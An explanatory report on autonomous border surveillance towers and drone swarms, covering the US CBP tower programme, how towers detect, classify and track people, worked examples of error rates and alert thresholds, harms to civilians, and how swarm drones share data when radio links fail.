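# Autonomous surveillance towers and drone swarms: reliability, human oversight and harm to civilians

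## What surveillance towers and drone swarms are

An autonomous surveillance tower is a mast with radar, cameras and software that detects, classifies and tracks objects and alerts an operator. A drone swarm is a group of drones that share data and divide tasks among themselves. People direct the group rather than each drone. Both exist because watching a large area takes many people, most of whom see nothing for most of a shift. Software can monitor the area around the clock, so a person has to look only when it raises an alert.

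Most of what the public knows about the towers comes from the border between the United States and Mexico, where US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) operates hundreds of them. Anduril Industries, a defence contractor, makes a model called Sentry. General Dynamics Information Technology (GDIT), a unit of the arms maker General Dynamics, makes a rival model that stands 80 or 120 feet tall. According to FedScoop's *New AI-powered surveillance towers are coming to the southern border*, the GDIT tower runs on solar panels and batteries, with a backup propane generator, and carries several cameras, thermal imaging for use in the dark and a laser that measures distance. Software shows several towers on one display at a command centre.

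The towers are meant mainly to replace people watching screens. In 2006 the governor of Texas, Rick Perry, spent $5 million on border cameras and streamed the footage to the web so that volunteers could monitor it. The audience dwindled because miles of empty border are dull to watch, according to Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* (2026). Paid staff face the same boredom, and their numbers have not kept up with the cameras and sensors. CBP wrote in 2022 that it expected autonomous systems to cut the number of people it needs for monitoring. One supporter, a consultant named Jorge Guajardo who is quoted in Axios' *San Diego's "virtual border wall"* (2023), also rates the towers above a wall or officers on horseback.

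In a drone swarm, the aircraft do not each need their own pilot, either in a cockpit or at a remote console. Each drone carries a sensor, a computer and a radio, and software divides the work among the group. Armed forces are the main buyers. Drones that do not share tasks in this way are not a swarm, even if there are many of them and they fly automatically. Rahman (2026) reported in *AI drone "first responders" could soon track migrants at US border* that in November 2026 the Border Patrol was exploring drones that would leave a docking station within five minutes of an alert from a tower and follow people or vehicles autonomously. CBP had not decided to buy any. The agency described a drone that answers an alert, with no sharing of tasks across a group, so it is not a swarm.

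### The basic terms, with one walker at night

When a person walks through open scrub at night, a mile from a tower, the radar picks up movement and the software registers that something is there, which is called *detection*. In *classification*, a thermal camera turns towards the spot, and the software compares the warm shape with the shapes in its training data and labels it a person rather than a cow or a truck. *Identification* means deciding who the walker is or what he is doing. He might be a migrant, a smuggler, or a rancher looking for a lost animal.

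Agencies and manufacturers use these words loosely. In CBP's 2020 announcement, reprinted in SM Corridor News' *Autonomous surveillance towers along the southwest border*, the algorithms "identify items of interest, such as people or vehicles", which this report calls classification. The distinction matters because a thermal image can show that a shape is human, but not the person's immigration status or intentions.

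As the walker moves, the software keeps a running estimate of his position and movement, called a *track*, so that it can match the next radar return to him instead of counting a new person. All of this happens on a computer at the tower, which is called *edge processing*, so the tower can send out alerts and images instead of continuous video. A satellite link is enough to carry these, so CBP can put a tower where there is no cable or chain of microwave relays.

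If the warm shape was a calf, the alert is a *false alarm*, meaning that no real object of interest caused it. If the walker passes without triggering an alert, that is a *miss*. *Precision* is the share of alerts that are correct. If a tower raises ten alerts in a night and seven are for real people, its precision is 70 per cent, even if another thirty people walked by undetected. Misses are harder to count because, unlike false alarms, they usually leave no record, and this affects much of the evidence.

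Some misses happen because hills or obstacles block a tower's view, not because the software fails. The ground a tower can actually see is its *viewshed*, as distinct from its advertised range. Anduril says its newest tower has a range of more than 5 miles without human help, and ExecutiveBiz's *CBP Buys Over 200 Anduril Extended Range Sentry Towers in $363M Deal* reports 7.5 miles with an operator. GDIT cites up to eight miles in testing, though its vice president Michael Wagner told FedScoop that the figure varies with the site and the terrain. A person hidden behind a ridge two miles away is within all these ranges but outside the viewshed.

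The remaining terms concern the person overseeing the system. An agent who must look at the image and approve before a patrol sets out is a *human in the loop*. If the agent only monitors the system, and the response goes ahead unless they stop it, they are a *human on the loop*. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. An agent may be showing automation bias if they send a patrol to a shape labelled "person" even though it looks rather like a calf.

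### Three decisions

What happens to the walker depends on three decisions: whether something is there, what it is, and what to do about it. A system can make any of these decisions or leave it to people, and a reader cannot tell which ones it makes from the word "autonomous" alone.

Border towers detect objects and do most of the work of identifying them. In The Markup's *The Future of Border Patrol* (2024), Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, described a slide from US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) in which a buried sensor alerts a tower, whose software then does all the identifying, classifying and tracking before handing over to humans. According to Construction Dive's summary of CBP's 2020 announcement, however, agents make the final determination of what the item is and whether it poses a threat. The two accounts are compatible, but they leave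 unclear how much an agent checks in practice when the screen already shows a label.

Agents still make the third decision, whether to send a patrol and whether to stop or arrest the walker, but automation can affect part of it. GDIT's towers sort detected movements by threat level, according to ExecutiveBiz's *GDIT Secures Potential $115M CBP Contract*, and that ranking influences which alert gets a response. The drones that the Border Patrol was exploring would go further, since an alert could automatically trigger a mild response by launching a drone to follow the person with a camera.

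Some military systems also take the third decision. People set the area, the kind of target and the time limits, and the software then selects an individual target and attacks it. Towers can also form part of a weapon system. In June 2026 the US State Department approved a sale of Anduril equipment to Kuwait, worth an estimated $1.98 billion, for defence against drones. *US approves Anduril C-UAS sale to Kuwait* (Binnie, 2026) lists Sentry towers, interceptor drones and Anduril's Lattice command software in the package. Some of CBP's towers already use Lattice to combine data from separate systems. The approval does not show that the equipment has been deployed, and the equipment list does not show who would order an interceptor to launch. But the same kind of tower can send data to a patrol car in Texas or a weapon in the Gulf, and a classification error has very different consequences in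 the two places.

### The US tower programme

CBP groups its older and newer border towers under a programme called Integrated Surveillance Towers. The best account of the programme's size is the *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026), a report on CBP's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published it in June. The report gives two figures for towers already in the field, 803 and 830. Later coverage by EFF and others used 830, but 803 seems more reliable because CBP officials told GAO that they would add 1,497 new towers to the existing ones, and 803 plus 1,497 equals the 2,300 towers planned by March 2034.

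Only some of those 803 towers are autonomous. The total also includes fixed towers and remote video towers from earlier programmes, some of which CBP is now refitting with new radars and cameras. In an announcement carried by HSToday's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection Set to Purchase 200 Extended Range Sentry*, Anduril says that over 350 of its standard towers are in operation, which would be a little under half of GAO's count. Officials described the 1,497 additions as long-range autonomous towers for coastal and maritime areas. The expansion is therefore largely for watching water, but most of the existing evidence comes from desert and scrub.

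The planned number of towers has grown quickly. GAO gives the earlier plan as a "notional" 350, and The Intercept (2024) found a network of over 1,000 towers in that year's budget request, also due in 2034. These two figures are inconsistent and may not count the same things, but each is less than half the current plan.

No comparable total exists for the cost. The programme has run since 2022 without a DHS-approved baseline, the document that would set its budget, schedule and performance goals. Officials expect about $1 billion from the 2025 budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The law requires the systems it funds to be autonomous, according to GDIT in *Autonomous surveillance towers certified for U.S. border monitoring by GDIT* (Taylor, 2026). The $1 billion is new money for buying and upgrading towers, but several headlines have mistaken it for the price of the whole expansion.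 In 2024, when the plan was much smaller, The Intercept put the programme's cost at $6 billion. CBP officials told GAO that they need more money than currently planned to maintain the towers once they are up.

In December 2025 CBP ordered more than 200 Extended Range Sentry Towers from Anduril. Defense Daily reports a one-year contract worth $363 million, while Bloomberg Law's *Anduril's Border Surveillance Tower Leads R&D Program Contracts* (2026) puts the order at $367 million or more. Either figure comes to roughly $1.8 million a tower. Anduril had supplied CBP with five test towers in 2019. By June 2026 it had delivered more than 40 of the new model and was building more than 15 a month.

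GDIT's order followed in June 2026. It is worth $71 million, could rise to $115 million, and falls under a $1.8 billion framework contract from 2023 that also includes Elbit Systems of America and Advanced Technology Systems. To field 1,497 towers by March 2034, CBP would need about 16 a month from mid-2026, close to what Anduril says it already builds. The plan is large but plausible, although CBP's commissioner, Rodney Scott, told lawmakers in April that the difficulty was supply chains, not signing contracts.

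CBP and its predecessors have tried this before. In 1998 the Immigration and Naturalization Service formally established the Integrated Surveillance Intelligence System (ISIS), which was meant to combine buried sensors with cameras on poles. *A Review of Remote Surveillance Technology Along U.S. Land Borders* (2005), by the DHS Office of Inspector General, put spending on ISIS and its successor at more than $429 million and found that the parts did not work together. Cameras did not turn towards a sensor when it went off, and they could not detect movement by themselves. About 90 per cent of responses to sensor alerts ended in false alarms, according to Nextgov's *IG* (2005), and agents spent hours investigating what was often legitimate activity. DHS conceived the next system, a "virtual fence" called SBInet, in 2005. According to GAO, it had cost nearly $1 billion and covered 53 miles of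 Arizona when DHS cancelled further purchases in January 2011. Reason puts the cost at $3 billion, but the auditors' figure is more trustworthy. Maass told Reason that the present strategy is the one that has been failing since the 1990s. This is a fair warning about procurement but weaker evidence about the current machines, because they can turn a camera automatically and sort people from animals, which ISIS could not do.

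### Four kinds of harm

Civilians can suffer from these systems when the software goes wrong, and also when it works as designed.

The most familiar harm is misidentification. Wagner of GDIT has described training data that distinguish between a cow, a person, a person with a long rifle, and a person with a backpack "full of potential contraband". A tower camera cannot see inside a backpack, and a hiker with camping gear has much the same outline as a smuggler. Such an error may lead to a stop by armed agents who expect trouble at the border, or to a strike in war. Results from one setting are therefore poor evidence of how serious an error would be in the other, even where the software is similar.

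A tower can also *miss a person in danger*. Someone lost in the desert in summer may need the patrol a tower would summon. CBP says its towers first use radar to scan for movement, so a person who has collapsed may be harder to detect than one who is still walking.

People can be *pushed onto deadlier routes* even when the towers make no errors. Those who know where the towers are walk around them, and the detour may be longer, steeper and drier. Washington Technology cites a 2020 RAND study in which crossers took detours to avoid towers, and a 2025 study in the journal *Political Geography* in which those who avoided surveillance zones doubled their water loss. Neither study tested the newest towers. Better detection could make this harm worse by driving people further out, or reduce it if so much of the border were watched that detours were no longer worthwhile.

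Finally, people who live near a tower may be *watched at home*. Vendors told Axios that they can program towers to leave out certain areas, such as houses on private ranches. In San Clemente, a Californian city well north of the border, CBP asked to put an Anduril tower on a ridge 1.5 miles inland that overlooks most of the city. The tower's stated purpose was to watch the sea. City officials proposed an agreement that would prohibit surveillance of neighbourhoods, but CBP rejected it, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported CBP seeks to install surveillance tower over populated city* (2026). Most of the planned towers are bound for coastal and maritime areas, so other towns may face the same situation.

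## How a tower detects, classifies and tracks

Anduril's standard tower has a 33-foot mast, according to the programme description in HigherGov's *CBP*. DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025) describes how the tower works. The radar detects movement, the camera turns to the spot without an operator, software labels the object, and the system alerts a user and keeps tracking. Missing a person on foot, mislabelling an object and following a resident home with the camera can each begin at a different step between the radar and the agent's phone.

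Each step works only on what the previous step passes along, so losses compound. Suppose, using invented figures, that the radar detects 95 per cent of walkers, the camera captures 95 per cent of those, the software recognises 90 per cent of the people in the camera's pictures, and the radio link delivers 95 per cent of the alerts. Only about 77 walkers in 100 would then produce an alert that reaches an agent, although the maker could truthfully advertise 90 per cent for the software alone.

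### The radar cue and the camera

A ground radar sends out radio waves and detects their echoes. The delay gives an object's distance, and the direction of the beam gives its bearing. A small change in the echo's frequency, the Doppler shift, gives the object's speed towards or away from the tower. Rocks and hillsides send back strong echoes but do not move, so the radar uses the shift to distinguish a walker from the slope behind him.

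Relying on movement also creates blind spots. Someone who walks across the beam at a right angle is neither approaching nor receding, so the Doppler shift from their body falls almost to zero, although their swinging arms and legs still cause some. Someone who sits down to rest may disappear from the radar. Cattle, rain and branches in the wind produce moving echoes too. An engineer can set the radar to ignore very slow movement, which filters out much of the movement of branches but also hides a tired group that is barely walking.

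The cue can also come from a sensor in the ground, the link that failed in ISIS. DHS's inventory lists a newer kit, then still in development, in which a motion sensor wakes a high-resolution camera after other sensors have confirmed the movement. The confirmation saves power and cuts false alarms, but it also adds a point at which the system can miss a real vehicle.

In the next step, which engineers call *slew-to-cue*, a motor turns the camera to the bearing that the radar supplied. A small error in aim matters more with distance. A camera pointing half a degree off is aimed 24 metres to one side of a walker at 2.8 km and 70 metres to one side at 8 km. The error may come from the radar or from a mast that the crew set up slightly out of line. Anduril claims in Defense Advancement's *New Mobile Surveillance Tower for Autonomous Force Protection & Counter UAS* that one person with no special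 training can position and calibrate its mobile version in under 20 minutes, but any misalignment left after setup will shift every later cue by the same angle.

A camera can also look at only one place at a time. GDIT's tower can track hundreds of objects at once, according to FedScoop. If a single camera spent five seconds on each of 200 moving objects, a full round would take almost 17 minutes, enough time for a person to walk 1.2 km at 1.2 metres a second. GDIT fits several cameras, which shortens the round, but the software still has to choose which echo to photograph first, and a person whose echo resembles a cow's may not be photographed for a long time.

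### How many pixels a person fills

Once the camera points the right way, the software is limited by how much detail it receives. For example, a thermal camera with 512 rows of pixels and a vertical field of view of 2 degrees covers about 98 metres of height at 2.8 km, so each row covers 19 cm and a person 1.8 metres tall fills about 9 rows. At 8 km it covers 279 metres, so each row covers 55 cm and the person fills about 3 rows.

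A person's image also gets narrower with distance. Someone half a metre across covers between 2 and 3 columns of pixels at 2.8 km and less than one at 8 km, and the total image shrinks from about 25 pixels to about 3. A calf 1 metre high and 1.3 metres long, standing side-on, covers 5 rows by 7 columns at 2.8 km, which is plainly a different shape from a person. At 8 km it covers roughly 2 by 2, and a single frame contains very little information to distinguish it from a person.

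DHS lists the standard Anduril tower's range as 1.5 miles for people and 3 miles for vehicles, while company materials that EFF consulted list 1.7 and 2.2 miles. Shephard Media's *New Anduril extended range sensor deployed at US–Mexican border* gives the extended-range model's ranges as 8 and 12 km (5 and 7.5 miles) and calls the longer one "operator mode". The next table applies the example camera, which is not any maker's actual camera, to each of these advertised ranges.

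| Claim | Distance | Rows filled by a 1.8 m person |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Anduril tower, people (DHS) | 2.4 km | 11 |
| Standard Anduril tower, people (EFF) | 2.7 km | 10 |
| CBP's planned consolidated towers, help with classifying (EFF) | 4.8 km | 5 |
| Extended-range Anduril tower, autonomous (Shephard Media) | 8 km | 3 |
| Extended-range Anduril tower, operator mode (Shephard Media) | 12 km | 2 |
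| GDIT tower in testing (FedScoop) | 12.9 km | 2 |

A longer lens recovers the detail. With a field of half a degree instead of 2 degrees, the person at 8 km fills 13 rows. But if the sensor has 640 columns, the image is only 87 metres wide at that distance, and a bearing error of half a degree would leave him outside it. The longer lens also magnifies every movement of the mast. If wind tilts the mast by a twentieth of a degree, the image shifts by about 50 rows, several times his height. Shimmering air blurs the image further. On a summer evening the ground can be as warm as a person's clothes, so a thermal image shows little contrast at any magnification.

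Much of the confusion about range comes from not distinguishing detection from classification. According to EFF, the consolidated towers can automatically detect and track objects up to 7.5 miles away, but help agents classify them only up to 3 miles away. A gap is to be expected, since noticing a warm moving dot takes far fewer pixels than deciding what it is. Defense Daily gives a single range of 6.2 miles for detecting, tracking, identifying and classifying with an older type, the Integrated Fixed Tower. None of these figures comes with a detection rate, though the range at which a tower finds nine walkers in ten would be shorter than the range at which it finds half of them.

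The separate figure for operator mode probably reflects the same limit. Beyond about 8 km, a person takes over at least part of the job and can zoom in, watch how the dot moves and use their knowledge of the area. This uses some of the labour the tower was bought to save. On open ground, a circle of 12 km radius covers 452 square km, and more than half of that area lies outside the 8 km circle. Work on the autonomous range continued after CBP accepted the tower. According to Anduril's own announcement, carried by HSToday, the company enlarged the software team refining long-range autonomy after the acceptance test of November 2024.

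All of these distances apply only when nothing blocks the tower's view. Unmanned Airspace's *Anduril launches Extended Range Sentry Tower for autonomous detection* qualifies the company's figures with "with unobstructed line of sight". On flat land, a two-metre bank 2 km from a 33-foot mast hides roughly the next 500 metres of ground, or about 180 metres if the mast is 80 feet tall. Across most of that ground, part of a standing adult would be visible above the bank, but someone lying down would be hidden.

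### Labels and scores

The image then goes to a neural network, a program with millions of internal numbers. Engineers have trained it by showing it labelled pictures and adjusting those numbers until its answers match the labels. A detection network draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class, such as "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Software then discards any box whose score is below a threshold.

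Many such networks shrink the image in stages. After an eightfold reduction, the 9-row person from the example takes up about one cell of the grid, and the 3-row person less than half a cell. Enlarging the picture beforehand gives the network more cells but no new detail.

A score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that a box has an 80% chance of holding a person. Of 100 boxes with that score, 80 might hold people, or only 60. The only way to find out is to check a sample against the truth at the tower's own site, because a network that is well calibrated in Arizona may be overconfident on a foggy coast. The list of classes is also short, with FedScoop mentioning cars, people, animals and other objects. A person leading a horse or carrying a child on his shoulders fits none of these neatly, and the network may assign whichever class the outline most resembles.

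GDIT uses local training data to prepare its models for unfamiliar surroundings. Wagner told the news site Defense One that the models learn from what has been seen at the border over the past 10 or 20 years. That should help with cows in scrub, but the archive contains only what earlier cameras and agents detected. If they missed people hiding under juniper trees, those people are absent from the training pictures, and the network may miss others like them. Coastal towers, such as the one proposed for San Clemente, also monitor water, where desert pictures are of little use.

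More specific labels are even harder to assign. Wagner's training categories include a person with a long rifle, but he later told FedScoop that recognising a weapon or a large backpack was a future goal that would take time and help from human operators. His later account is more plausible, because a rifle is only a few centimetres thick and, at 2.8 km, each row of pixels in the example camera covers 19 centimetres. DHS recorded a similar goal for separate CBP software that looks for people in photographs from field cameras. It wanted the software to detect vehicles and people with long rifles as well, and to exclude animals.

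### The tracking filter

A tracking filter is used to work out where the walker is going and whether the figure in the next frame is the same man, since a label on one frame shows neither. The filter repeats three operations: predict, match and update. A common version is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It combines a forecast with a measurement and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain.

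Suppose a man is walking along a straight trail. The filter's current estimate puts him at the 100-metre mark, moving at 1.2 metres a second. The radar sweeps past every 10 seconds.

In the *predict* step, the filter forecasts that he will be at 112 metres after 10 seconds. He may have sped up or slowed down, so the filter attaches an uncertainty to the forecast, say a standard deviation of 6 metres.

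*Match.* The radar reports an echo at 120 metres, with a standard deviation of 8 metres, and the filter checks whether it belongs to the same man. Both the forecast and the measurement can be wrong, so the standard deviation of the difference between them is the square root of 6² + 8², or 10 metres. A typical rule accepts any echo within three times that distance of the forecast, here between 82 and 142 metres. The filter therefore matches this echo to the man, but it would have started a new track for one at 150 metres.

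*Update.* The new estimate lies between the forecast and the measurement. The weight on the measurement is K = P / (P + R), where P is the variance of the forecast (6² = 36) and R is the variance of the measurement (8² = 64). K is therefore 0.36, so the filter moves the estimate 36 per cent of the way from 112 to 120 metres, to about 114.9. The standard deviation falls to 4.8 metres, lower than that of either the forecast or the radar alone. Because the new estimate puts the man slightly further along than forecast, the full filter also raises its estimate of his speed slightly, and then the cycle repeats.

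The arithmetic is reliable, and most errors come from matching echoes to tracks. If the man walks behind a ridge for a minute, the filter can only predict his position. With an uncertainty of 0.5 metres a second in his speed, the standard deviation of his position grows from 4.8 to about 30 metres, and the zone in which the filter will accept an echo stretches to more than 90 metres either side of the forecast. A cow that wanders into that zone can take over the track, and if the software keeps labels with tracks, it will label the cow a "person". A stricter rule would drop the track early, but the system would then count the man as a new person when he reappeared.

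Groups cause a different error. Five people walking in close file may return a single echo and appear as one track. If three then go left at a fork and two go right, the next sweep returns two echoes that both fit the track's predicted position. A simple tracker assigns the nearer echo to the existing track and opens a new track for the other. If the pair's echo is too weak to open a track, those two people disappear from the display. A tracker that averages the echoes does worse, because it follows a point midway between the two groups, where nobody is walking. Better trackers keep several possible pairings of echoes and tracks in memory for a few sweeps, then choose the one that fits best. This takes more computing power, and the result is still a guess when two people of similar size cross paths and separate.

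Both problems can arise when a person passes from one tower's coverage to the next. Each tower has its own small error in bearing. If two towers each misplace a man by 24 metres in opposite directions, their reports lie 48 metres apart, and a tracker that matches only reports within 30 metres of each other will show two men. Widening the limit to 50 metres fixes this case but merges two people who are 40 metres apart. There may also be a strip of ground between the towers that neither covers, and a walker needs more than five minutes to cross 400 metres of it. GDIT promotes communication between its towers as a way of "closing gaps". Sharing data helps with the mismatched positions, but it adds no information about ground that neither tower can observe.

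Broken tracks also make totals unreliable. According to the announcement in HSToday, Anduril's standard towers have autonomously identified "hundreds of thousands" of border crossings. That number could be too high if the towers count one person three times because the track broke into three, or too low if they count five people walking in single file as one. It also doesn't show how many people the towers missed.

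CBP told the city of San Clemente that it would set the proposed tower to avoid scanning homes, but that the tower might keep tracking smugglers through residential streets if it detected them at sea and they came ashore, according to a staff report that EFF quotes. The setting would limit only where the tower looks for new objects, not where it follows objects it is already tracking. Matching detections to existing tracks is also hardest on a street full of pedestrians, so the tower could start out tracking a suspected smuggler and end up tracking an uninvolved pedestrian.

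### Position and alert

An agent needs a person's location on a map, but a camera gives only a direction, not a distance. Software can estimate the distance from where the person's feet meet the ground, but from a 33-foot mast the line of sight at 2.8 km is so shallow that an error of one pixel row moves the estimate by more than 50 metres on flat land. Radar avoids this error by timing its echo. GDIT's laser avoids it too but needs a clear line to the target, and if the beam hits a bush in front of the person, the map will show the person at the bush. An error of 50 metres hardly matters to a patrol looking for footprints, but it can matter a good deal if there is a canyon between the agent and a person who needs water, or if the tower is directing a weapon.

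Finally, the system sends the alert. According to HigherGov, a web page and a mobile app alert agents with sounds and visual signals, so they "do not need to watch screens". Each alert includes the object's location and images, according to a CBP privacy analysis quoted by EFF. In a document from Privacy International (2019), Anduril says that an operator may dismiss the alert or open the image feed before deciding whether to respond. Anduril also says that the system does not use facial recognition.

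The alert can still fail at this point. The towers use cellular and radio mesh networks, and if a message arrives ten minutes late, a person on foot will be some 700 metres from the marked spot. An agent may be busy, or may dismiss an alert because the last twenty were cattle. In the industry briefing that The Markup obtained, CBP complained that, with the older systems, agents who spend long shifts at screens miss too many crossings. It wants operators to check the system only periodically. That would relieve the boredom, but operators who look only at alerts cannot notice what the software missed.

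### What edge processing saves, and what it costs

Sending alert images instead of continuous video greatly reduces the data a tower has to send. A video stream of 5 megabits a second adds up to 54 gigabytes a day, while 500 alert images of 200 kilobytes each add up to 0.1 gigabytes, 540 times less. Averaged over the day, the images need less than 10 kilobits a second, a small load for a satellite link.

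Nobody can later check what the tower neither sent nor stored. A false alert set off by a calf leaves a picture. But if a woman walks past and the software scores her just below the threshold, there may be no picture, track or log entry. If she died, someone investigating months later could not tell whether the tower missed her, a hill hid her or she took another route.

SBInet, the virtual fence that DHS later abandoned, was designed to keep more footage than the autonomous towers. In a privacy assessment, CBP described cameras that would record the border continuously. The system would routinely overwrite the recordings, but the agency would have up to 30 days to save footage of an important event. In the analysis that EFF quotes, the autonomous towers store imagery as separate events that an agent can replay. If the towers keep nothing else, an auditor can examine only the moments that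 the software selected. A vessel-detection system in the DHS inventory similarly divides objects into "items of interest" and others, and does not share the second group with the agency's other detection systems. A boat wrongly sorted into that group would therefore escape those systems too.

This could be avoided even with limited bandwidth, because a tower could record everything locally and send only alerts. Thirty days of the example video come to 1.6 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Several cameras would need several drives, and a technician would have to collect them. Even a random 1 per cent sample, about 14 minutes and just over half a gigabyte a day, would let an auditor estimate how often people pass without an alert. Privacy is a better objection, since a month of video that could prove a missed detection in the desert would, in San Clemente, also show people in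 their gardens.

EFF points out that CBP, in its analysis, mentions a possible 30-day limit on keeping imagery but also says that training data "should not be deleted". The two statements could be consistent if only some images become training data. Even so, the agency may keep a picture of a passer-by indefinitely to improve the software while having no record of a person the system failed to detect.

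### Why most alerts can be false

A low error rate can still produce mostly false alerts when harmless objects greatly outnumber people of interest. In a hypothetical example, a tower's sensors register 50,000 harmless objects in a day, counting each animal, swaying bush and passing truck every time it appears, and 40 groups of people. If the software raises an alert for 1 per cent of the harmless objects and 90 per cent of the groups, it produces 500 false alerts and 36 correct ones.

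That gives 500 false alerts and 36 true ones. Only about 7 per cent of the alerts are correct (the software's precision), even though the software is right about 99 per cent of harmless objects. For even half the alerts to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.07 per cent, or one harmless object in 1,400.

The result depends heavily on the place. On a remote mountain pass with 2,000 harmless objects a day and the same 40 groups, the same software would produce 20 false alerts and reach a precision of 64 per cent. The problem may be worse at sea than in the desert. The DHS inventory describes its vessel system as meant for waters with heavy commercial and recreational traffic, where the software can correctly label a fishing boat with people on board and still raise a useless alert. Sharper cameras don't prevent such false alarms, or those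 caused by ranchers and hikers on land.

A standard remedy is to ask for more than one look. Suppose that the network recognises a person in 70 per cent of single frames and mistakes a harmless object for a person in 5 per cent. The software now raises an alert only if at least three of five frames show a person. If the errors in the five frames are independent, the probability of an alert for a real person is the sum of the chances of exactly three, four and five detections:

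10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

The same sum with 0.05 in place of 0.7 and 0.95 in place of 0.3 gives 0.0012. Detection therefore rises from 70 to 84 per cent, while false alarms fall from 5 to 0.12 per cent, or from 2,500 to 58 for the 50,000 harmless objects. Both improvements depend entirely on the assumption of independence.

The network's errors across five frames of the same bush are likely to be correlated, because a bush with the outline of a crouching man in one frame has much the same outline a second later. The three-of-five rule works as calculated if a 5 per cent error rate means that the network misclassifies each bush in one frame out of twenty. But if it misclassifies the same 5 per cent of bushes in every frame, the rule removes nothing and all 2,500 false alerts remain. The truth is probably somewhere in between. If the network misclassifies just 1 per cent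 of objects nine times out of ten and the rest about 4 per cent of the time, the average error rate is still 5 per cent, but the rule leaves about 530 false alerts instead of 58.

Misses also repeat, because a person lying under a tree is as hard to recognise in the fifth frame as in the first. If the 70 per cent detection rate means that three people in ten are hidden in every frame, the tower will detect 70 per cent of people over five frames, not 84 per cent. Correcting this takes a different kind of sensor or a different angle rather than more frames from the same spot, which is part of the appeal of combining reports from several drones.

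### Moving the threshold

Someone has to choose the score at which the software raises an alert. Raising this threshold cuts false alarms but misses more real people. The table uses the same 50,000 harmless objects and 40 groups as the earlier example, and assumes that the scores for each follow a bell curve. The curves are placed so that one threshold reproduces that example's rates of 1 and 90 per cent.

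| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | False alerts a day | Groups found | Groups missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 97.5% | 2,500 | 39 | 1 | 1.5% |
| Middle | 1% | 90% | 500 | 36 | 4 | 7% |
| High | 0.1% | 70% | 50 | 28 | 12 | 36% |
| Very high | 0.01% | 46% | 5 | 18 | 22 | 78% |

If an operator takes 20 seconds over each alert, one tower creates 14 hours of work a day at the low setting, three hours at the middle setting and 26 minutes at the high setting. The high setting misses three times as many groups as the middle one, though its lighter workload may appeal to a small station with many towers. A maker who quotes only precision could present the last row as the best performance in the table, although the tower misses more than half of the groups that pass it at that setting.

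A better network or camera moves the two curves further apart and improves every row. Moving the threshold only trades misses for false alarms or the reverse, and the right balance depends on the purpose. Someone searching for a lost hiker should accept hundreds of false alarms from cattle to avoid one miss. Where an alert can lead to a strike, a false alarm may kill someone, so a threshold suited to that search would be reckless.

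In daily use, complaints from agents are likely to push the threshold up. Agents see every false alarm, but nobody at the station knows about the groups the tower missed, so nobody complains about them. An engineer who adjusts the software in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it issue fewer alerts, and will not know how many more people it misses as a result unless someone sends test walkers past the tower and counts the alerts.

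## How a drone swarm shares and confirms what it sees

A tower sees a person on foot from one side, while several drones can look from different sides and compare what they find. A swarm could therefore catch mistakes that a tower would pass on to an agent, but only if the drones are looking at the same person and do not all make the same mistake.

### What makes a group of drones a swarm

There is no agreed definition of a drone swarm. *Defining the Swarm* (Haider and Schmidt, 2022) describes how NATO's drone specialists began drafting one and soon ran into difficulty, because a developer cares about how the swarm works internally, while a soldier facing it cares mostly about how many drones are coming. GAO's *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023) sets a minimum of three drones, which may follow flight paths fixed in advance, take orders from a ground station or a lead drone, or decide among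 themselves using shared information.

Drones that only follow fixed paths are not a swarm, because they do not share data or tasks. In a light show, a ground station sends each drone its program before take-off, according to Ingenia's *How do drone displays work?*, and the drones cannot adapt by themselves. If one fails, the rest carry on and leave a gap in the picture. Fifty drones flown by fifty pilots are not a swarm either, even if the pilots talk by radio. Haider and Schmidt point out that an observer cannot tell whether coordinated movement comes from collective intelligence or some other means of control, so a video of drones in formation is poor evidence of a swarm.

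Suppose six drones search six square kilometres of scrub, one square kilometre each. When a walker leaves one drone's area, that drone sends the neighbouring drone his track, the track's uncertainty and the label assigned to him. The neighbouring drone can then point its camera at his predicted position instead of starting a new search.

If a drone fails, the others stop receiving its regular messages and take over its square. They commonly use an auction to decide which drone will cover it. Each remaining drone calculates how much extra flying time it would need and sends that figure to the others as a bid. The lowest bidder with enough battery takes the square. The group needs no central computer for this. *UAVs Meet LLMs* (2025), a survey of drone research, lists such redundancy among the advantages of swarms over single drones.

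### When the links fail

The auction depends on the drones receiving each other's messages. For *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) flew eight small drones outdoors and found that each received only about 60 per cent of the messages it should have. Messages took 0.3 to 0.6 seconds to arrive on average in one flight, and the slowest in a later round of tests took more than two seconds. The researchers had rejected central control because the drones' lightweight radios were too unreliable for it. More capable radios would have severely cut flight time.

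To allow for lost messages, the drones broadcast their predicted positions for the next four seconds and repeated the broadcast every half second. If 40 per cent of messages go missing, the chance that at least one of five arrives is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99 per cent. The system detected all 140 collisions that the researchers tried to force, on average 3.2 seconds in advance, and the drones braked in time. But the 99 per cent figure assumes that each message is lost independently, and a ridge or a jammer can block all five.

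Repeating messages is also a slow way to find out that a drone has gone. At the same loss rate, with two messages a second, the swarm would lose five messages in a row from a healthy drone about 15 times in a 20-minute flight. Waiting for ten missed messages takes five seconds and reduces false alarms to about one in seven flights. Until the drones agree, two of them may fly to the same square, or each may assume the other has it.

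In *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (2026), five drones stayed together and avoided collisions indoors and among trees outdoors without exchanging messages. However, a drone that cannot send messages cannot pass a track to another drone or request a second look from one.

A drone that loses satellite navigation can estimate its own movement by following fixed features in its camera images, but small errors accumulate. At an error of 1 per cent of the distance flown, it would misplace itself and everyone it sees by 20 metres after 2 km. *Spoofing*, the transmission of false satellite signals, may be worse. If a spoofer shifts every drone's position by the same 200 metres, their reports will still agree, and a patrol that follows them will go to the wrong place.

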